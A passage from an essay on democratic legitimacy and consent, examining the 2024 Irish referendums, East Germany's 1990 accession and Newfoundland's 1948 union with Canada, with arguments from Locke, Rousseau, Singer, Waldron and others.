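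On 8 March 2024 voters rejected the family amendment by 67.7% and the care amendment by 73.9%. *In Ireland, voters reject referendums on definition of family* (McMorrow, 2024) reports that the care vote was the largest No vote in any Irish referendum. Ireland's electoral commission then surveyed people who had voted (Coimisiún Toghcháin, *Report on the Referendums on Family and Care*, 2024). Of those who voted No on the family amendment, 38% gave as their main reason that "durable relationships" was poorly defined, and 32% said the wording was confusing or unclear. On the care amendment, 24% of No voters complained of unclear wording. The commission could not tell voters which relationships would count as durable, because the courts would have had to decide that later. Some households received its explanatory booklet only three days before the vote.

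The assembly's proposals never reached the ballot, so the public did not overrule it, and nobody knows whether the proposals would have passed. Some people who found the government's care clause too weak might have supported a stronger one, while others might have feared its cost. According to Verfassungsblog's *Rejecting Lip Service or Validating 1930s Family Values* (2024), the votes also differed because in 2018 the constitution blocked a specific reform, whereas the 2024 amendments were more abstract. An assembly can help voters understand a proposal if the government keeps to it and explains what it would do, but the assembly's authority doesn't extend to different wording that ministers write afterwards.

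### What authorizes the first vote

Constituent power is the legal term for a people's claimed right to remake its basic law. The French priest and pamphleteer Emmanuel-Joseph Sieyès gave the idea its classic form in 1789. He argued that a parliament has only the powers that a constitution gives it, so it cannot rewrite that constitution on its own authority. In his view, the nation can rewrite the constitution and is not bound by any earlier one.

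A nation cannot vote until somebody has decided who belongs to it, what the question is and how large a majority is enough. If only the people may decide these things, they must first vote on them, and that vote needs rules too.

Existing law can stop the regress. Chile's Congress amended the 1980 constitution to provide for its own replacement, which gave the 2020 referendum a clear legal basis. But this meant that the legal authority to abolish Pinochet's constitution came from that same constitution. Another answer is that people can supply the missing authority later by accepting the result. Ireland adopted its present constitution in 1937 by a popular vote that the previous constitution did not provide for. The new constitution won 56.5% of the vote, and hardly anyone now questions its authority.

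Pinochet's constitution is a reason to doubt that later acceptance is enough to give a constitution authority. According to the official results, more than two thirds of voters approved it in 1980, but the dictatorship held the vote without an electoral register. Chilean politicians then worked within the constitution for decades. If a popular vote followed by long use were sufficient, it would have had full authority.

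A more modest answer is that a vote to begin doesn't need much authority, because it decides so little. Chile's 2020 referendum did not itself change any laws. An elected parliament can fairly ask such a question under its ordinary powers, as long as most of the authority for the new constitution has to come from the final vote. This defence fails if the first vote hands over power that the final vote can't take back. In Venezuela in 1999, an assembly with a popular mandate to write a constitution began curbing the existing congress and courts before the public had voted on its text. Chile's agreement prevented this by barring the Convention from taking over the functions of government.

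Control over what is put to a vote matters as much as the vote itself. Laffoy told the Irish committee that under the constitution "the people are sovereign", but any amendment has to start as a bill in parliament. Irish voters can approve or reject an amendment but cannot propose one, so nobody could vote for the assembly's wording in 2024.

### Judging a text and living under it

Approving a change in stages can be reasonable even for someone who expects to reject it. Suppose a voter thinks a new constitution has a 40% chance of making the country 10 units better off and a 60% chance of making it 10 units worse off. If she had to accept it unseen, she would expect to lose 2 units, so she should vote No. Now suppose that drafting costs 1 unit and that the finished text will show her which kind of constitution it is. She can approve a good one and reject a bad one, so the process is worth

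0.4 × 10 − 1 = 3 units

She should vote to begin the process, although she will probably vote No on the result. A politician who treated her first vote as support for whatever followed would be misreading it.

A text rarely reveals so much. If it has a 70% chance of looking good to her when the constitution would turn out well, and a 30% chance when it would turn out badly, the process is worth

0.4 × 0.7 × 10 − 0.6 × 0.3 × 10 − 1 = 0

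At that level of accuracy, she gains nothing from the extra stage.

Irish abortion law shows how a constitutional amendment can have effects that voters did not foresee. The amendment of 1983 was a single sentence that any voter could read, and its supporters meant it to prevent abortion. In 1992 the Supreme Court ruled that a 14-year-old girl, pregnant after a rape and at risk of suicide, could lawfully have an abortion, because the amendment gave equal protection to her life. Voters then had to decide separately whether women could travel abroad for abortions and receive information about them. A citizens' assembly in 1983 might have noticed some of these problems, but voters could not have learned from the text how courts would apply it to cases that had not yet arisen.

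Voters can judge a constitution from experience only if they get to vote again later. New York State asks its voters every 20 years whether to call a convention to revise its constitution. In 2017 they voted no by a wide margin, perhaps because they were content with the constitution or because they distrusted whoever would revise it.

Staged approval also requires that people can stop at each stage. In Chile they could, because courts and ministries kept working under the 1980 constitution while the Convention drafted a new one. Most parties on the No side also promised not to block a second attempt, and Gonzalez-Ocantos and Melendez think it was reasonable for voters who disliked both the old constitution and the new text to vote No and wait for a better offer. Voting No was still a gamble for them. The second text also failed, and Boric announced there would be no third attempt during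 his term.

Rejecting a text is harder if the old arrangement has decayed in the meantime. Return to the voter whose text tells her everything, and suppose that rejecting it now costs 5 units because officials have already begun to dismantle what it was to replace. The process is then worth

0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 5 − 1 = 0

She would still reject a bad text, since losing 5 units is better than losing 10. But she no longer has any reason to vote to start the process, and if she had done so because someone assured her that she could always reject the text later, she could fairly complain.

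## East Germany in 1990: elected representatives who dissolved their own state

By August 1990 East Germany's parliament could hardly have kept the country as it was. The country had given up its currency in July, and many of its factories were surviving on emergency loans. On the night of 22 August the deputies voted to join West Germany, which would end both their state and their parliament. They did this without a referendum, relying on an election five months earlier in which most voters had chosen parties that promised unification.

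### From the election to the end of the state

East Germany, officially the German Democratic Republic (GDR), was a communist state of about 16 million people. Its rulers opened the Berlin Wall in November 1989 after weeks of protest, and by early 1990 about 2,000 people a day were leaving for the West. On 18 March 1990, East Germans elected their parliament, the Volkskammer, in its only free election.

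Turnout was 93.4%, according to the Bundestag's *The freely elected People's Chamber*. The Alliance for Germany, three conservative parties backed by West German chancellor Helmut Kohl, won 48% of the vote. It had promised a rapid currency union and unification as soon as possible. The Social Democrats won 21.8%, and the PDS, the renamed communist party, won 16.3%. Alliance 90, which included many of the dissidents who had led the protests, won 2.9%.

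Lothar de Maizière, a Christian Democrat, formed a government with the Social Democrats and the liberals. On 17 June the DSU, a small party in the Alliance, surprised him with a motion for the GDR to join West Germany that same day. According to a Bundestag research note, a majority seemed ready to agree, and de Maizière prevented the vote only with difficulty. On 1 July the West German D-mark replaced East Germany's currency.

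In August de Maizière called a special sitting to settle the date of accession. According to the official minutes, the Volkskammer's *30. Tagung (Sondertagung)* (1990), the DSU again proposed joining at once and lost by 183 votes to 56, with 125 abstentions. Shortly before three in the morning, the deputies voted by 294 to 62, with seven abstentions, to join on 3 October. Because this changed the constitution, it needed a two-thirds majority, and the 294 votes exceeded two thirds of all 400 members.

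The two governments signed the Unification Treaty, about 1,000 pages long, on 31 August. Both parliaments approved it on 20 September, and the GDR ceased to exist two weeks later.

### Article 23 or Article 146

West Germany's constitution of 1949, the Basic Law, offered two ways to unite Germany. Under Article 23, other parts of Germany could join, and the Basic Law would then apply there. The Saarland, which France had controlled after the war, joined this way in 1957. Under Article 146, the German people could freely adopt a new constitution, which would replace the Basic Law on the day it took effect.

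De Maizière's coalition chose Article 23, mainly because it was faster. The GDR could join by its own declaration, whereas a new constitution would need an assembly to draft it and probably a referendum. The constitutional lawyer Badura, in *Das Grundgesetz*, emphasised that accession preserved constitutional continuity. West Germany's courts, treaties and membership of the European Communities could carry on as before. Speed also mattered because unification needed the Soviet Union's agreement, and nobody knew how long Mikhail Gorbachev would stay in power.

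Supporters of Article 146 thought that East Germans should help write the rules of the state they were joining. Blätter (1990), a political monthly, printed an appeal in which law professors called for a constituent assembly. They argued that this would respect the dignity of people who had won their freedom at considerable risk. East German dissidents and party representatives had drafted a new constitution for the GDR at the Round Table, a forum that had shared power with the last communist government, but the Volkskammer did not adopt their draft.

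Germany could have used both routes, uniting under Article 23 and then writing a constitution under Article 146. The treaty kept a revised Article 146 and recommended that the united parliament consider using it within two years. In *Wie offen ist die Verfassungsfrage nach der Herstellung der staatlichen Einheit Deutschlands?*, Blumenwitz (1991) therefore considered the constitutional question still open after unification. A parliamentary commission later proposed amendments to the Basic Law, but no replacement and no referendum. With unification complete, politicians had little reason to reopen a constitution that most of them liked.

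### What voters could see from East Germany

East Germans knew the system they were joining better than almost any other electorate facing such a change. Most had watched West German television for years, and millions had visited the West since the Wall opened. They could see its shops, elections and unemployment figures, and could ask West Germans about them in their own language.

But West Germany could show them only what life was like in an established market economy. No country had ever switched a planned economy to a strong foreign currency overnight. The two governments settled the terms in May, after the election, and converted wages at one to one. This was very popular but disastrous for exporters. In 1989 East German firms spent, on average, about 4.40 East German marks to earn one D-mark in the West. A typical firm whose costs were mostly wages now had to spend nearly 4.40 D-marks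 to earn one. Customers at home could also buy Western goods for the first time, and often preferred them.

Employment in East Germany fell by more than a third, from about 9.7 million in 1989 to a little over 6 million in 1993. Registered unemployment was only around 15%, because many people had retired early, entered training schemes or moved west. The annual number of births fell by about 60% between 1989 and 1994, which gives some idea of how uncertain people felt.

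Some of this was foreseeable. West Germany's central bank had recommended converting wages at two to one, and Oskar Lafontaine, the West German Social Democrats' candidate for chancellor, warned of mass unemployment. Kohl told East Germans that nobody would be worse off and many would be better off. As in Britain in 2016, many voters heard a roughly correct warning but believed someone else. But few people in March 1990 expected the Soviet Union, the GDR's most important customer, to break up within two years.

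### Joining before the terms were settled

When the deputies voted to join the Federal Republic, the negotiators had not finished the treaty. Gregor Gysi, the leader of the PDS, told the Volkskammer that the ownership of land and homes, tenants' rights and women's right to abortion were still unsettled. If the GDR committed itself to a date, he said, its government would have nothing left to bargain with.

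In the resolution, the Volkskammer said it expected the treaty to be ready by 3 October. Jens Reich, a scientist and dissident, pointed out that this was only an expectation, because nobody could attach conditions to an accession under Article 23. Wolfgang Thierse, for the Social Democrats, answered that waiting would not strengthen the GDR's position, because it could not credibly threaten to stay out.

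Both men seem to have been right. The GDR had lost most of its bargaining power when it gave up its currency, and the August vote removed the rest. Thierse's party had insisted on keeping the freedom to reject a bad treaty, and formally the deputies did keep it. But if they had rejected the treaty in September, the accession would still have gone ahead, and the West German parliament would have written the transitional rules alone. Unlike Chile's voters, who could keep their old constitution by rejecting a finished text, the Volkskammer could no longer keep the old state by the time of its second vote.

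### What a mandate tells representatives to do

De Maizière said in April that the voters' mandate required his government to unite Germany as quickly as possible and on terms as good as necessary. He then argued that Article 23 was the best way to do both. The first claim rests on the idea that a representative carries out voters' instructions, while the second relies on the representative's own judgment about how to do so.

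On the delegate view, representatives carry out their voters' instructions without changing them. The Volkskammer's president, Sabine Bergmann-Pohl, took this view after the August vote when she said the deputies had followed the will of the voters.

On the trustee view, representatives use their own judgment about what is good for their constituents. Edmund Burke gave the classic statement of this view in 1774, when he told the voters of Bristol that a representative "owes you, not his industry only, but his judgment", and betrays them if he sacrifices it to their opinion. Bristol's merchants later disliked his support for freer trade with Ireland, and he withdrew from the 1780 election when he saw that he would lose.

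On the night of 22 August, Gysi argued like Burke. He said politicians sometimes have to tell people unwelcome truths, and that the terms of accession would matter to voters by 1991 or 1993 even if voters did not see this yet. But he also said voters had elected the Volkskammer to secure those terms, which is a delegate's argument. Politicians commonly switch between the two views depending on which supports their position.

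The delegate view gives the better defence of the decision to unite, because the voters' instruction was unusually clear. It is much less useful for questions that hardly anyone had discussed in March, such as who owned a house that the communist state had confiscated in 1955. A delegate without instructions has to guess or go back and ask the voters. This is a serious weakness when a decision is transformative, because voters cannot give instructions about outcomes they have not imagined.

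The trustee view is better suited to surprises, but it depends on voters being able to remove a trustee whose judgment was poor. The Volkskammer's decision took away much of that power. East Germans could still punish the parties responsible at the all-German election in December 1990, but by then they made up only about a fifth of the electorate, and they could not elect another Volkskammer to reverse the decision.

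### Why winning an election does not show support for each policy

Suppose a party promises to introduce the D-mark at once, adopt the Basic Law unchanged and return confiscated houses to their former owners. Its only rival opposes all three policies. Each of 100 voters chooses the party she agrees with on most issues.

| Voters | D-mark at once? | Basic Law unchanged? | Return the houses? | Vote |
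|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Yes | Yes | No | First party |
| 20 | Yes | No | Yes | First party |
| 20 | No | Yes | Yes | First party |
| 40 | No | No | No | Rival |
| Total in favour | 40 | 40 | 40 | First party wins 60 to 40 |

The first party wins by 60 to 40, although each of its policies would lose a separate vote by 60 to 40. Political scientists call this Ostrogorski's paradox, after Moisei Ostrogorski, who criticised parties in 1902 for forcing voters to accept policies in bundles. The winners would be wrong to claim a mandate for any of their three policies.

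The example treats the three issues as equally important, which they rarely are. Suppose 60 voters want the D-mark so much that they ignore everything else. The first party still wins by 60 to 40, this time with majority support for the D-mark. But it would win even if all 100 voters disliked its plans for the constitution and the houses, so its victory is not evidence of support for either plan.

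This is closer to what happened in 1990. Unity and the D-mark dominated the campaign, and the coalition parties together won about 75% of the vote. But that spring a deputy told the Volkskammer about a poll, published on 10 April, in which 42% of East Germans wanted a new constitution for the GDR, 38% wanted a new one for all of Germany and only 9% wanted the Basic Law as it stood. He was defending the Round Table's draft, so he had a reason to cite the poll, and it doesn't show how many people would have accepted slower unification in return for a new constitution. Even if de Maizière was right to choose Article 23, though, the results make it very hard to claim that voters had chosen it in March.

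### Whether a legislature may give away its power

In section 141 of his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), John Locke argued that lawmakers cannot transfer the power of making laws to anyone else, which rules out what the Volkskammer did.

1. A legislature has its power only because the people granted it.
2. A grant conveys only what the people giving it intended, and they gave the legislature power "to make laws, and not to make legislators".
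3. So the legislature cannot put another lawmaker in its place.

A neighbour who holds the keys to a house while its owner is away may let in a plumber, but she cannot give him the house. Locke added in section 217 that if a legislature delivers its people into the power of a foreign state, it dissolves the government, and the people are free to set up a new one.

This argument is weaker against the Volkskammer than it first appears, even though the Volkskammer handed lawmaking for 16 million people to a parliament in Bonn. The second step depends on what the people intended, and in March 1990 most voters supported parties that openly meant to end the GDR. DW's *Reunify, but when?* describes preparing for accession as the new parliament's main aim. The Volkskammer was doing what most voters had asked for, much like someone who sells a neighbour's house at the owner's request.

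That seems a good answer to Locke, but only for a legislature whose voters knew before the election that it would give up its power. It would not justify what Newfoundland's legislature did in 1934, when it handed its powers to appointed commissioners without asking voters first. It also doesn't show that East Germans who voted for the PDS had agreed to the dissolution of their state. Locke thought that people who form a political society accept majority decisions within it, but the East German majority was dissolving that society into a larger one.

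East Germans were also represented in the new parliament, which removes much of Locke's worry about obeying lawmakers whom the people have not chosen. Blätter (1990) records that 144 members of the Volkskammer, including 23 from the PDS, sat in the West German Bundestag until the December election. They were a minority but had the same right to speak and vote as other members.

### The Lisbon judgment applied to 1990

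Germany's Federal Constitutional Court returned to the question in 2009, when it ruled on the EU's Lisbon Treaty. Gysi co-led one of the challengers, the parliamentary group of the Left party, which had succeeded the PDS. The court allowed Germany to ratify the treaty once parliament had strengthened its own say in European decisions, but it limited the powers that later parliaments could give away.

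The Federal Constitutional Court began from the citizen's right to vote. It reasoned that electing a parliament would lose its meaning if that parliament no longer had enough power to decide anything important, so a voter can go to court when her representatives give too much away. Representatives may share many powers with the EU, because the member states can still change the treaties or leave. But they may not take Germany into a European federal state, because that would transfer sovereignty irrevocably. The court reserved that step "to the directly declared will of the German people alone", based on the people's constituent power, which elected representatives do not hold.

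The GDR joined a federal state without its people directly declaring their will. This involves no legal contradiction, because the Basic Law did not bind the Volkskammer and had provided for new members since 1949. One might also say that a single German people was reuniting, whereas the Federal Constitutional Court denied in *Act Approving the Treaty of Lisbon compatible with the Basic Law* (2009) that a single European people exists. That helps explain why few people in 1990 saw accession as submission to foreigners. But the court required the people's direct consent to joining a federal state because a country could not reverse that step. The GDR could not reverse it either, and in 2016 the same court confirmed that no German state may secede.

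If the Lisbon principle is right, East Germans should have had a referendum. There was time for one, contrary to the usual excuse, because the government could have added a question about unification to the ballot in the local elections on 6 May. The D-mark had not yet arrived, so voters could still have refused without being left in a state that could no longer finance itself. A second question could have asked them to choose between Article 23 and Article 146. By September, a referendum on the treaty would have been much less useful, because a No could no longer have kept the GDR in existence unless the Volkskammer had first delayed accession.

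De Maizière's defenders can reply that nobody would have learned anything new from a referendum. Voters had already made their wishes clear in the March election, seven weeks before the May elections, on a turnout even higher than Denmark's for its second vote on Maastricht. This argument is convincing about unity, where the result was hardly in doubt, but not about the constitution, since the March election had revealed very little about what voters wanted from it.

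### Later acceptance

No serious movement to restore the GDR ever appeared. In a 2019 Pew Research Center survey, about nine in ten people in both parts of Germany called unification a good thing. In the east, the share who rated their lives at seven or more out of ten rose from 15% in 1991 to 59% in 2019. But in a survey the German government reported that year, only 38% of East Germans considered unification a success, and 57% felt like second-class citizens.

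Chileans' later acceptance of Pinochet's constitution is hard to trust as evidence because they first lived with it under a dictatorship. East Germans could campaign freely against the new order from its first day, so their acceptance is better evidence. It is still imperfect because respondents under 47 in 2019 had been too young to vote in March 1990, and older ones had lived for nearly three decades in the country they were judging.

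The two surveys are compatible if East Germans approve of unification but resent how politicians carried it out. Much of that resentment concerns the Treuhand, the agency that took over more than 8,000 state firms and sold or closed most of them. These firms employed about four million people in mid-1990, and roughly 2.5 million of those jobs were gone by the end of 1994. On 17 June 1990, the Volkskammer passed the law governing the agency's work, which hardly anyone had discussed in the election three months earlier.

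## Newfoundland, 1933 to 1949: lost self-government and the minority that was outvoted

East Germans who opposed unification were outvoted and lost their state. The same had happened to voters in Newfoundland, a large island off Canada's east coast that also governed Labrador on the mainland. In a 1948 referendum, 52.3% of voters chose to join Canada and 47.7% chose self-government, and Newfoundland became part of Canada the next year. Many in the minority believed that Britain had promised them self-government. Did these people consent to the end of their country, and if not, why should the result have bound them?

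### How Newfoundland gave up its parliament

Newfoundland had governed itself since 1855, and from 1926 Britain recognised it as a dominion, equal in status to Canada and Australia. The First World War added about $35 million to its public debt, and then the price of fish fell. According to Heritage Newfoundland and Labrador's *Collapse of Responsible Government, 1929-1934*, the government owed $97 million by 1932 and could not borrow more. After a crowd protesting against corruption ransacked the legislature building, Frederick Alderdice, a merchant, won the election of June 1932. He had promised to consider letting an appointed commission run the country until conditions improved.

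Britain and Canada feared that a Newfoundland default would damage their own credit, so they helped to pay the interest on its debt on condition that it accept a royal commission of enquiry. None of the commission's three members was a Newfoundlander. In November 1933 the commission recommended that appointed commissioners govern until the country could support itself and its people asked for self-government back. Britain told Alderdice not to hold an election or a referendum on the plan. The legislature met on 27 November, approved the plan and closed on 2 December. *The Debates of the Newfoundland Legislature 1933* (Newfoundland and Labrador House of Assembly, 2010) records Alderdice describing his people as half-starved and asking, "would we not give up almost anything?"

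The British bill was first worded to revoke Newfoundland's constitution, but ministers accepted an amendment that only suspended it (Hansard (1933), the official record of the British parliament). Six commissioners, three of them British, took over in February 1934 under a governor. When an MP asked in 1938 about restoring the old status, the minister answered that it would be premature because the island still could not support itself (Hansard (1938)). The Second World War then brought so much military spending that Newfoundland's government was lending money to Britain, but the commissioners stayed. When Newfoundlanders next voted, in 1946, almost half of those eligible had never voted before, according to Heritage Newfoundland and Labrador's *Impacts of the Collapse of Responsible Government*.

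### Who put union with Canada on the ballot

In 1946 Newfoundlanders elected a National Convention to recommend which forms of government a referendum should offer. It recommended self-government as it had existed before 1934 and continued rule by commissioners. Joseph Smallwood, the leading campaigner for union with Canada, moved to add union as a third option. The Convention refused by 29 votes to 16, but the British government added it in March 1948.

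The minister responsible, Philip Noel-Baker, defended this decision a year later in the debate on the *British North America Bill* (Hansard, 1949). He said that leaving union off the ballot would have disenfranchised a large number of voters, and that the result had shown they were a majority. This was a good answer to the charge that Britain had ignored the Convention, but Britain was hardly a neutral organiser. Heritage Newfoundland and Labrador's *Why did Confederation Win?* says the British and Canadian governments had decided that union should be the solution if they could get it.

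Sir Alan Herbert, an MP who had visited Newfoundland on an official mission in 1943, argued that a ballot with the Convention's two options would have produced the request for self-government that the terms of 1933 required. He was probably right, because self-government came first in June even with union on the ballot:

| Option | 3 June 1948 | 22 July 1948 |
|---|---|---|
| Self-government | 69,400 (44.6%) | 71,334 (47.7%) |
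| Union with Canada | 64,066 (41.1%) | 78,323 (52.3%) |
| Commissioners for five more years | 22,311 (14.3%) | Not on the ballot |

The Convention's ballot would also have left more options open. A restored Newfoundland parliament could still have negotiated with Canada and put the terms to voters, whereas no vote in Newfoundland alone could undo a union. Supporters of union would have had to wait, perhaps for years, under politicians who had no wish to give up their jobs, which would have been a real but temporary hardship.

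The July vote divided the country by region. On the Avalon Peninsula, which includes the capital, St John's, 66% chose self-government, while 70% of voters elsewhere chose union, according to Heritage Newfoundland and Labrador's *The 1948 Referendums*. The campaign also set Catholics against Protestants. The Catholic archbishop opposed union, and the Orange Order, a Protestant society, warned its members against Catholic influence. But religion alone does not explain the result. Heritage Newfoundland and Labrador's *Referendum Voting Trends by District* shows that St George's–Port au Port, on the west coast, was 77% Catholic and voted 57% for union, while Harbour Grace, on the Avalon, was 77% Protestant and voted 62% for self-government. Active History's *Newfoundland's 1948 Referendum* (2018) emphasises the unionists' promise of social security and their claim to speak for ordinary people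 against the elite.

The governor then appointed a delegation to settle the final terms in Ottawa. One delegate, the businessman Chesley Crosbie, refused to sign them and called them "financial suicide". The commissioners approved the terms for Newfoundland, so no elected Newfoundland body voted on them. Six members of the last parliament went to court, arguing that Britain could not legislate for the union without a request from a new Newfoundland parliament. Gilmore (1989) recounts in *Law, Constitutional Convention, and the Union of Newfoundland and Canada* that the trial judge called their claim "a dead horse" and held that Newfoundland had the status of a colony. The government's lawyers agreed that Britain had regained full power over Newfoundland when Newfoundland gave up self-government. But the attorney-general privately admitted there was "quite a formidable argument" that Britain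 had departed from a constitutional convention.

When Newfoundland accepted a suspension of self-government that it understood to be temporary, it therefore lost the legal standing to insist that the suspension end. Union took effect just before midnight on 31 March 1949, while an appeal was still pending in London, and some opponents flew flags at half-mast.

### Whether joining a society means accepting majorities

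The British Act declared that the people of Newfoundland had "by a majority" signified their wish to join Canada, but 71,334 people had voted for self-government instead. If they too consented to the union, they must have done so in some way other than by choosing it.

Locke would say that the outvoted minority had already agreed to be bound by the majority, by belonging to a political society at all. In sections 95 to 99 of the *Second Treatise*, he argues that people who unite into a society make one body, which can move in only one direction and so has to "move that way whither the greater force carries it", which is the will of the majority. Someone who joined but kept the right to ignore decisions she disliked would have given up nothing, and would not really have joined. Requiring everyone's agreement would not work, because illness and business alone would keep some people away from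 every meeting.

Locke's argument shows that a society needs some rule for deciding when its members disagree, but not that the rule must be a bare majority. He allows members to agree to require a larger majority. His comparison of a society to a moving body is also misleading, since a minority who care intensely may exert more force than a majority who care slightly.

The main difficulty is that hardly anyone in Newfoundland had chosen to join its political society, since they were born there. Locke answers that a person tacitly consents merely by being within a government's territory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation* (2007) recounts David Hume's reply that one might as well say a man carried aboard a ship asleep consents to the captain's authority by not jumping into the sea.

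Even someone who had joined voluntarily could have objected, as East Germans could, that people who agree to let a majority of a club's members set its policies have not obviously agreed to let that majority close the club.

Rousseau's claim that the outvoted are mistaken makes the dissenters' agreement seem more direct. In *The Social Contract* (1762), he says that members of an assembly vote on whether a proposal matches the general will, meaning what serves the common good, and not on whether they like it. He argues that a citizen who loses the vote still wants the common good, so if her side had won, she would not have got what she really wanted.

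Like the jury theorem, this argument needs a question with a right answer, and it is hard to see Newfoundland's referendum that way. A merchant in St John's who expected to lose from Canadian competition and a fisherman on the south coast who expected a Canadian pension could both have been right about their own interests. Rousseau also qualifies the argument by saying that the original agreement to form a society needs everyone's consent, and that the graver a question is, the closer the winning side should come to unanimity. By these standards, a 52.3% majority was a poor basis for ending Newfoundland's existence as a separate country.

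### Voting, staying and playing fair

Perhaps the dissenters consented to the result by voting. In *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (1979), the philosopher A. John Simmons allows that people can consent without saying so. Ward, in *Consent and Voting*, borrows Simmons's example of a chairperson who asks whether anyone objects to moving next week's meeting to another day. If no one speaks, everyone has agreed. Simmons thinks this works only if people know that silence will count as consent, have a reasonable time and an easy way to object, and can do so without suffering great harm.

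A referendum does not meet these conditions, because it gives no one a way to refuse. Newfoundlanders all became Canadians on the same night, whether they had voted for union, voted against it or stayed at home. A vote for self-government expressed a preference about the outcome, so it could not also have been the way to accept or reject the vote's authority, just as a prisoner who chooses a cell with a window has not agreed to be in prison. Ward accepts that voting sometimes involves consent, as when friends choose a restaurant by a show of hands, but he denies that it always does.

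Staying in Newfoundland after 1949 is even weaker evidence of consent. Leaving meant giving up a home and often a livelihood, and people who wanted to live in a self-governing Newfoundland had nowhere to go.

Peter Singer grants most of this in *Democracy and Disobedience* (1973). He thinks that taking part in a vote can create an obligation even without consent. When people disagree and each wants her own way, giving everyone one vote is a fair compromise. Someone who takes part leads the others to rely on her accepting the result. Similarly, a man who lets his friends buy him three rounds of drinks is obliged to buy one when his turn comes, even if he never promised to.

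In the Commons, Oliver Stanley, speaking for the opposition, pointed out that Britain had published the procedure months before the vote and that nobody seemed to have complained about it until their side was losing. He asked whether Herbert had received any protests at the time. Herbert admitted that he couldn't honestly say he had, apart from some "mutterings", and explained that the opponents of union had hoped to win. But people who would have held the other side to the result can't fairly reject it because they lost.

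Singer's argument seems to me stronger than any of the claims about consent, but it has limits. It applies only to people who took part, and more than 26,000 registered voters did not cast a valid vote in July. It is also weaker for people who had no good alternative to taking part. If supporters of self-government had boycotted the vote, they would have lost by more. The compromise also has to be fair. Each voter had one vote, but the British government had overruled the country's only elected body to set the choices. Herbert also complained that the commissioners had kept organisers of a petition for self-government off the radio, although two commissioners had used it to advocate union.

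A related argument appeals to the benefits of union. Newfoundlanders who had opposed it received Canadian family allowances like everyone else. The political theorist George Klosko argues that people who receive goods as essential as security owe their share in return, whether or not they asked for those goods. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation* reports the objection that the obligation then rests entirely on the importance of the goods and not on fairness. The argument also does not explain why the benefits should come from Canada rather than from a government in St John's.

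### Authority without anyone's consent

Some philosophers think the search for consent is a mistake. Jeremy Waldron, in *Law and Disagreement* (1999), starts from the fact that people need to act together but disagree about what to do, which he calls the circumstances of politics. Majority rule lets them decide while giving each person's opinion as much weight as it can have without counting for more than anyone else's. In his view, the losers should respect the result, even if they think it unwise, because the vote treated them as equals. González-Ricoy, in *Democratic Legitimacy and the Paradox of Persisting Opposition*, quotes Waldron's remark that law makes its demand on someone who believes "that the legislature is mistaken".

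*The Constitution of Equality* (Thomas Christiano, 2008) makes a similar argument but adds a reason why equal treatment has to be visible. People's judgments about justice are fallible and tend to favour their own interests, so citizens have good reason to distrust a ruler who merely assures them that he has weighed their interests equally. They can check whether they have an equal vote. Someone who defies the result because she thinks she knows better treats her fellow citizens as inferiors.

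These arguments don't depend on anyone's consent, and they explain why the anti-unionists owed the result some respect. But they support deciding together without establishing who should be included. The regional figures imply that about 49% of the July votes came from the Avalon. If each part of the country had decided for itself, with the Avalon governing itself and the rest joining Canada, the outvoted would have been 34% of voters on the Avalon and 30% elsewhere, or about 32% in all. The number of people living under an arrangement they had voted against would have fallen from about 71,000 to about 48,000.

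Hardly anyone wanted to divide the island, and there were good practical reasons not to, but those reasons have nothing to do with equal respect. In 1996, during the debate over whether to divide Quebec if it seceded, a member of parliament cited Newfoundland as a precedent for keeping a territory whole, according to openparliament.ca. The fact that Newfoundland was not partitioned does not settle whether the Avalon had a claim.

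David Estlund tries to keep some of the moral force of consent without requiring anyone to give it. His example in *Democratic Authority* (2008) is a flight attendant who, after a crash, orders a passenger to help the injured. The passenger refuses to accept her authority. Estlund reasons as follows:

1. Consent normally creates authority, and refusing it normally prevents authority.
2. Some consent has no effect because of how it came about, such as consent given at gunpoint.
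3. In the same way, a refusal may have no effect if it was wrong to refuse.
4. So the passenger is under the attendant's authority, just as if he had agreed.

Estlund calls this normative consent. *Against Normative Consent* (2016) gives the example of someone who needs a car to get urgent medical help, where the car's owner may have a duty to consent to its use. But the emergency alone may justify taking the car, in which case the imaginary consent adds nothing. Also, the fact that a refusal is wrong doesn't always give the other person authority. It may be wrong for a millionaire to refuse a beggar, but the beggar doesn't thereby acquire a right to the millionaire's wallet.

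The case against Newfoundland's dissenters depends heavily on what they supposedly had a duty to accept. It is hard to argue that they would have been wrong to refuse union itself, since the country was solvent and could apparently have governed itself. It is more plausible that they would have been wrong to refuse to settle the question by any vote, because the commissioners could not stay forever and somebody had to choose a successor. But a duty to accept some fair procedure would not have obliged them to accept whichever one the government preferred. Herbert proposed a reasonable alternative, in which Newfoundland would elect a parliament that could approve or reject the terms.

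Robert Paul Wolff takes the opposite extreme in *In Defense of Anarchism* (1970), denying that any majority has authority over a dissenter. He defines authority as the right to command and be obeyed. An autonomous person takes responsibility for her actions and does what she judges right, so she can never do something merely because someone commanded it. Authority and autonomy are therefore compatible only when everyone votes directly on every law and every vote is unanimous, since each person then obeys only what she has chosen.

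Wolff is right that a majority vote leaves the loser under rules she didn't choose. But requiring unanimity would have done worse in Newfoundland. In June 1948, 86% of voters chose something other than rule by commissioners, yet under a unanimity rule the commissioners would have stayed in power. Wolff can consistently answer that they would have had no authority either, but that doesn't help Newfoundlanders decide who should run the hospitals.

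### The democrat who lost

Suppose that a schoolteacher in St John's voted for self-government and is also a committed democrat. The philosopher Richard Wollheim noticed in 1962 that such a person seems to contradict herself. In González-Ricoy's version of the paradox, adapted to her case, she believes that:

1. Newfoundland ought to govern itself.
2. Whatever the majority chooses ought to happen.
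3. The majority has chosen union, which rules out self-government.
4. So union ought to happen.

Her first and last beliefs look incompatible. She could resolve the conflict by changing her mind, as Rousseau would advise. González-Ricoy objects that if all voters wanted only what the majority wanted, each would have to wait to learn what the others thought, and there would be no majority opinion to learn. She could instead drop the second belief and accept union only because resisting would be futile or harmful. But then she is no longer much of a democrat, since she would impose self-government if she could.

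*Wollheim's paradox of democracy* (1967) suggested the most convincing solution, which is that she is answering two questions. One is which arrangement would be best for Newfoundland, and the other is what the authorities should do now that people disagree and have voted. Similarly, a football manager can believe both that his team deserved to win and that the other team should get the cup. González-Ricoy draws a similar distinction between a judgment about policy and a judgment about procedure.

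Newfoundland does not fit this solution's assumptions well. González-Ricoy applies it only where citizens can adequately express dissent and the decision affects only members of the community. The teacher could still protest and campaign after 1949. But her second belief was about what "the majority" chooses, and the majority that could reverse the decision now included the rest of Canada.

### When losing is permanent

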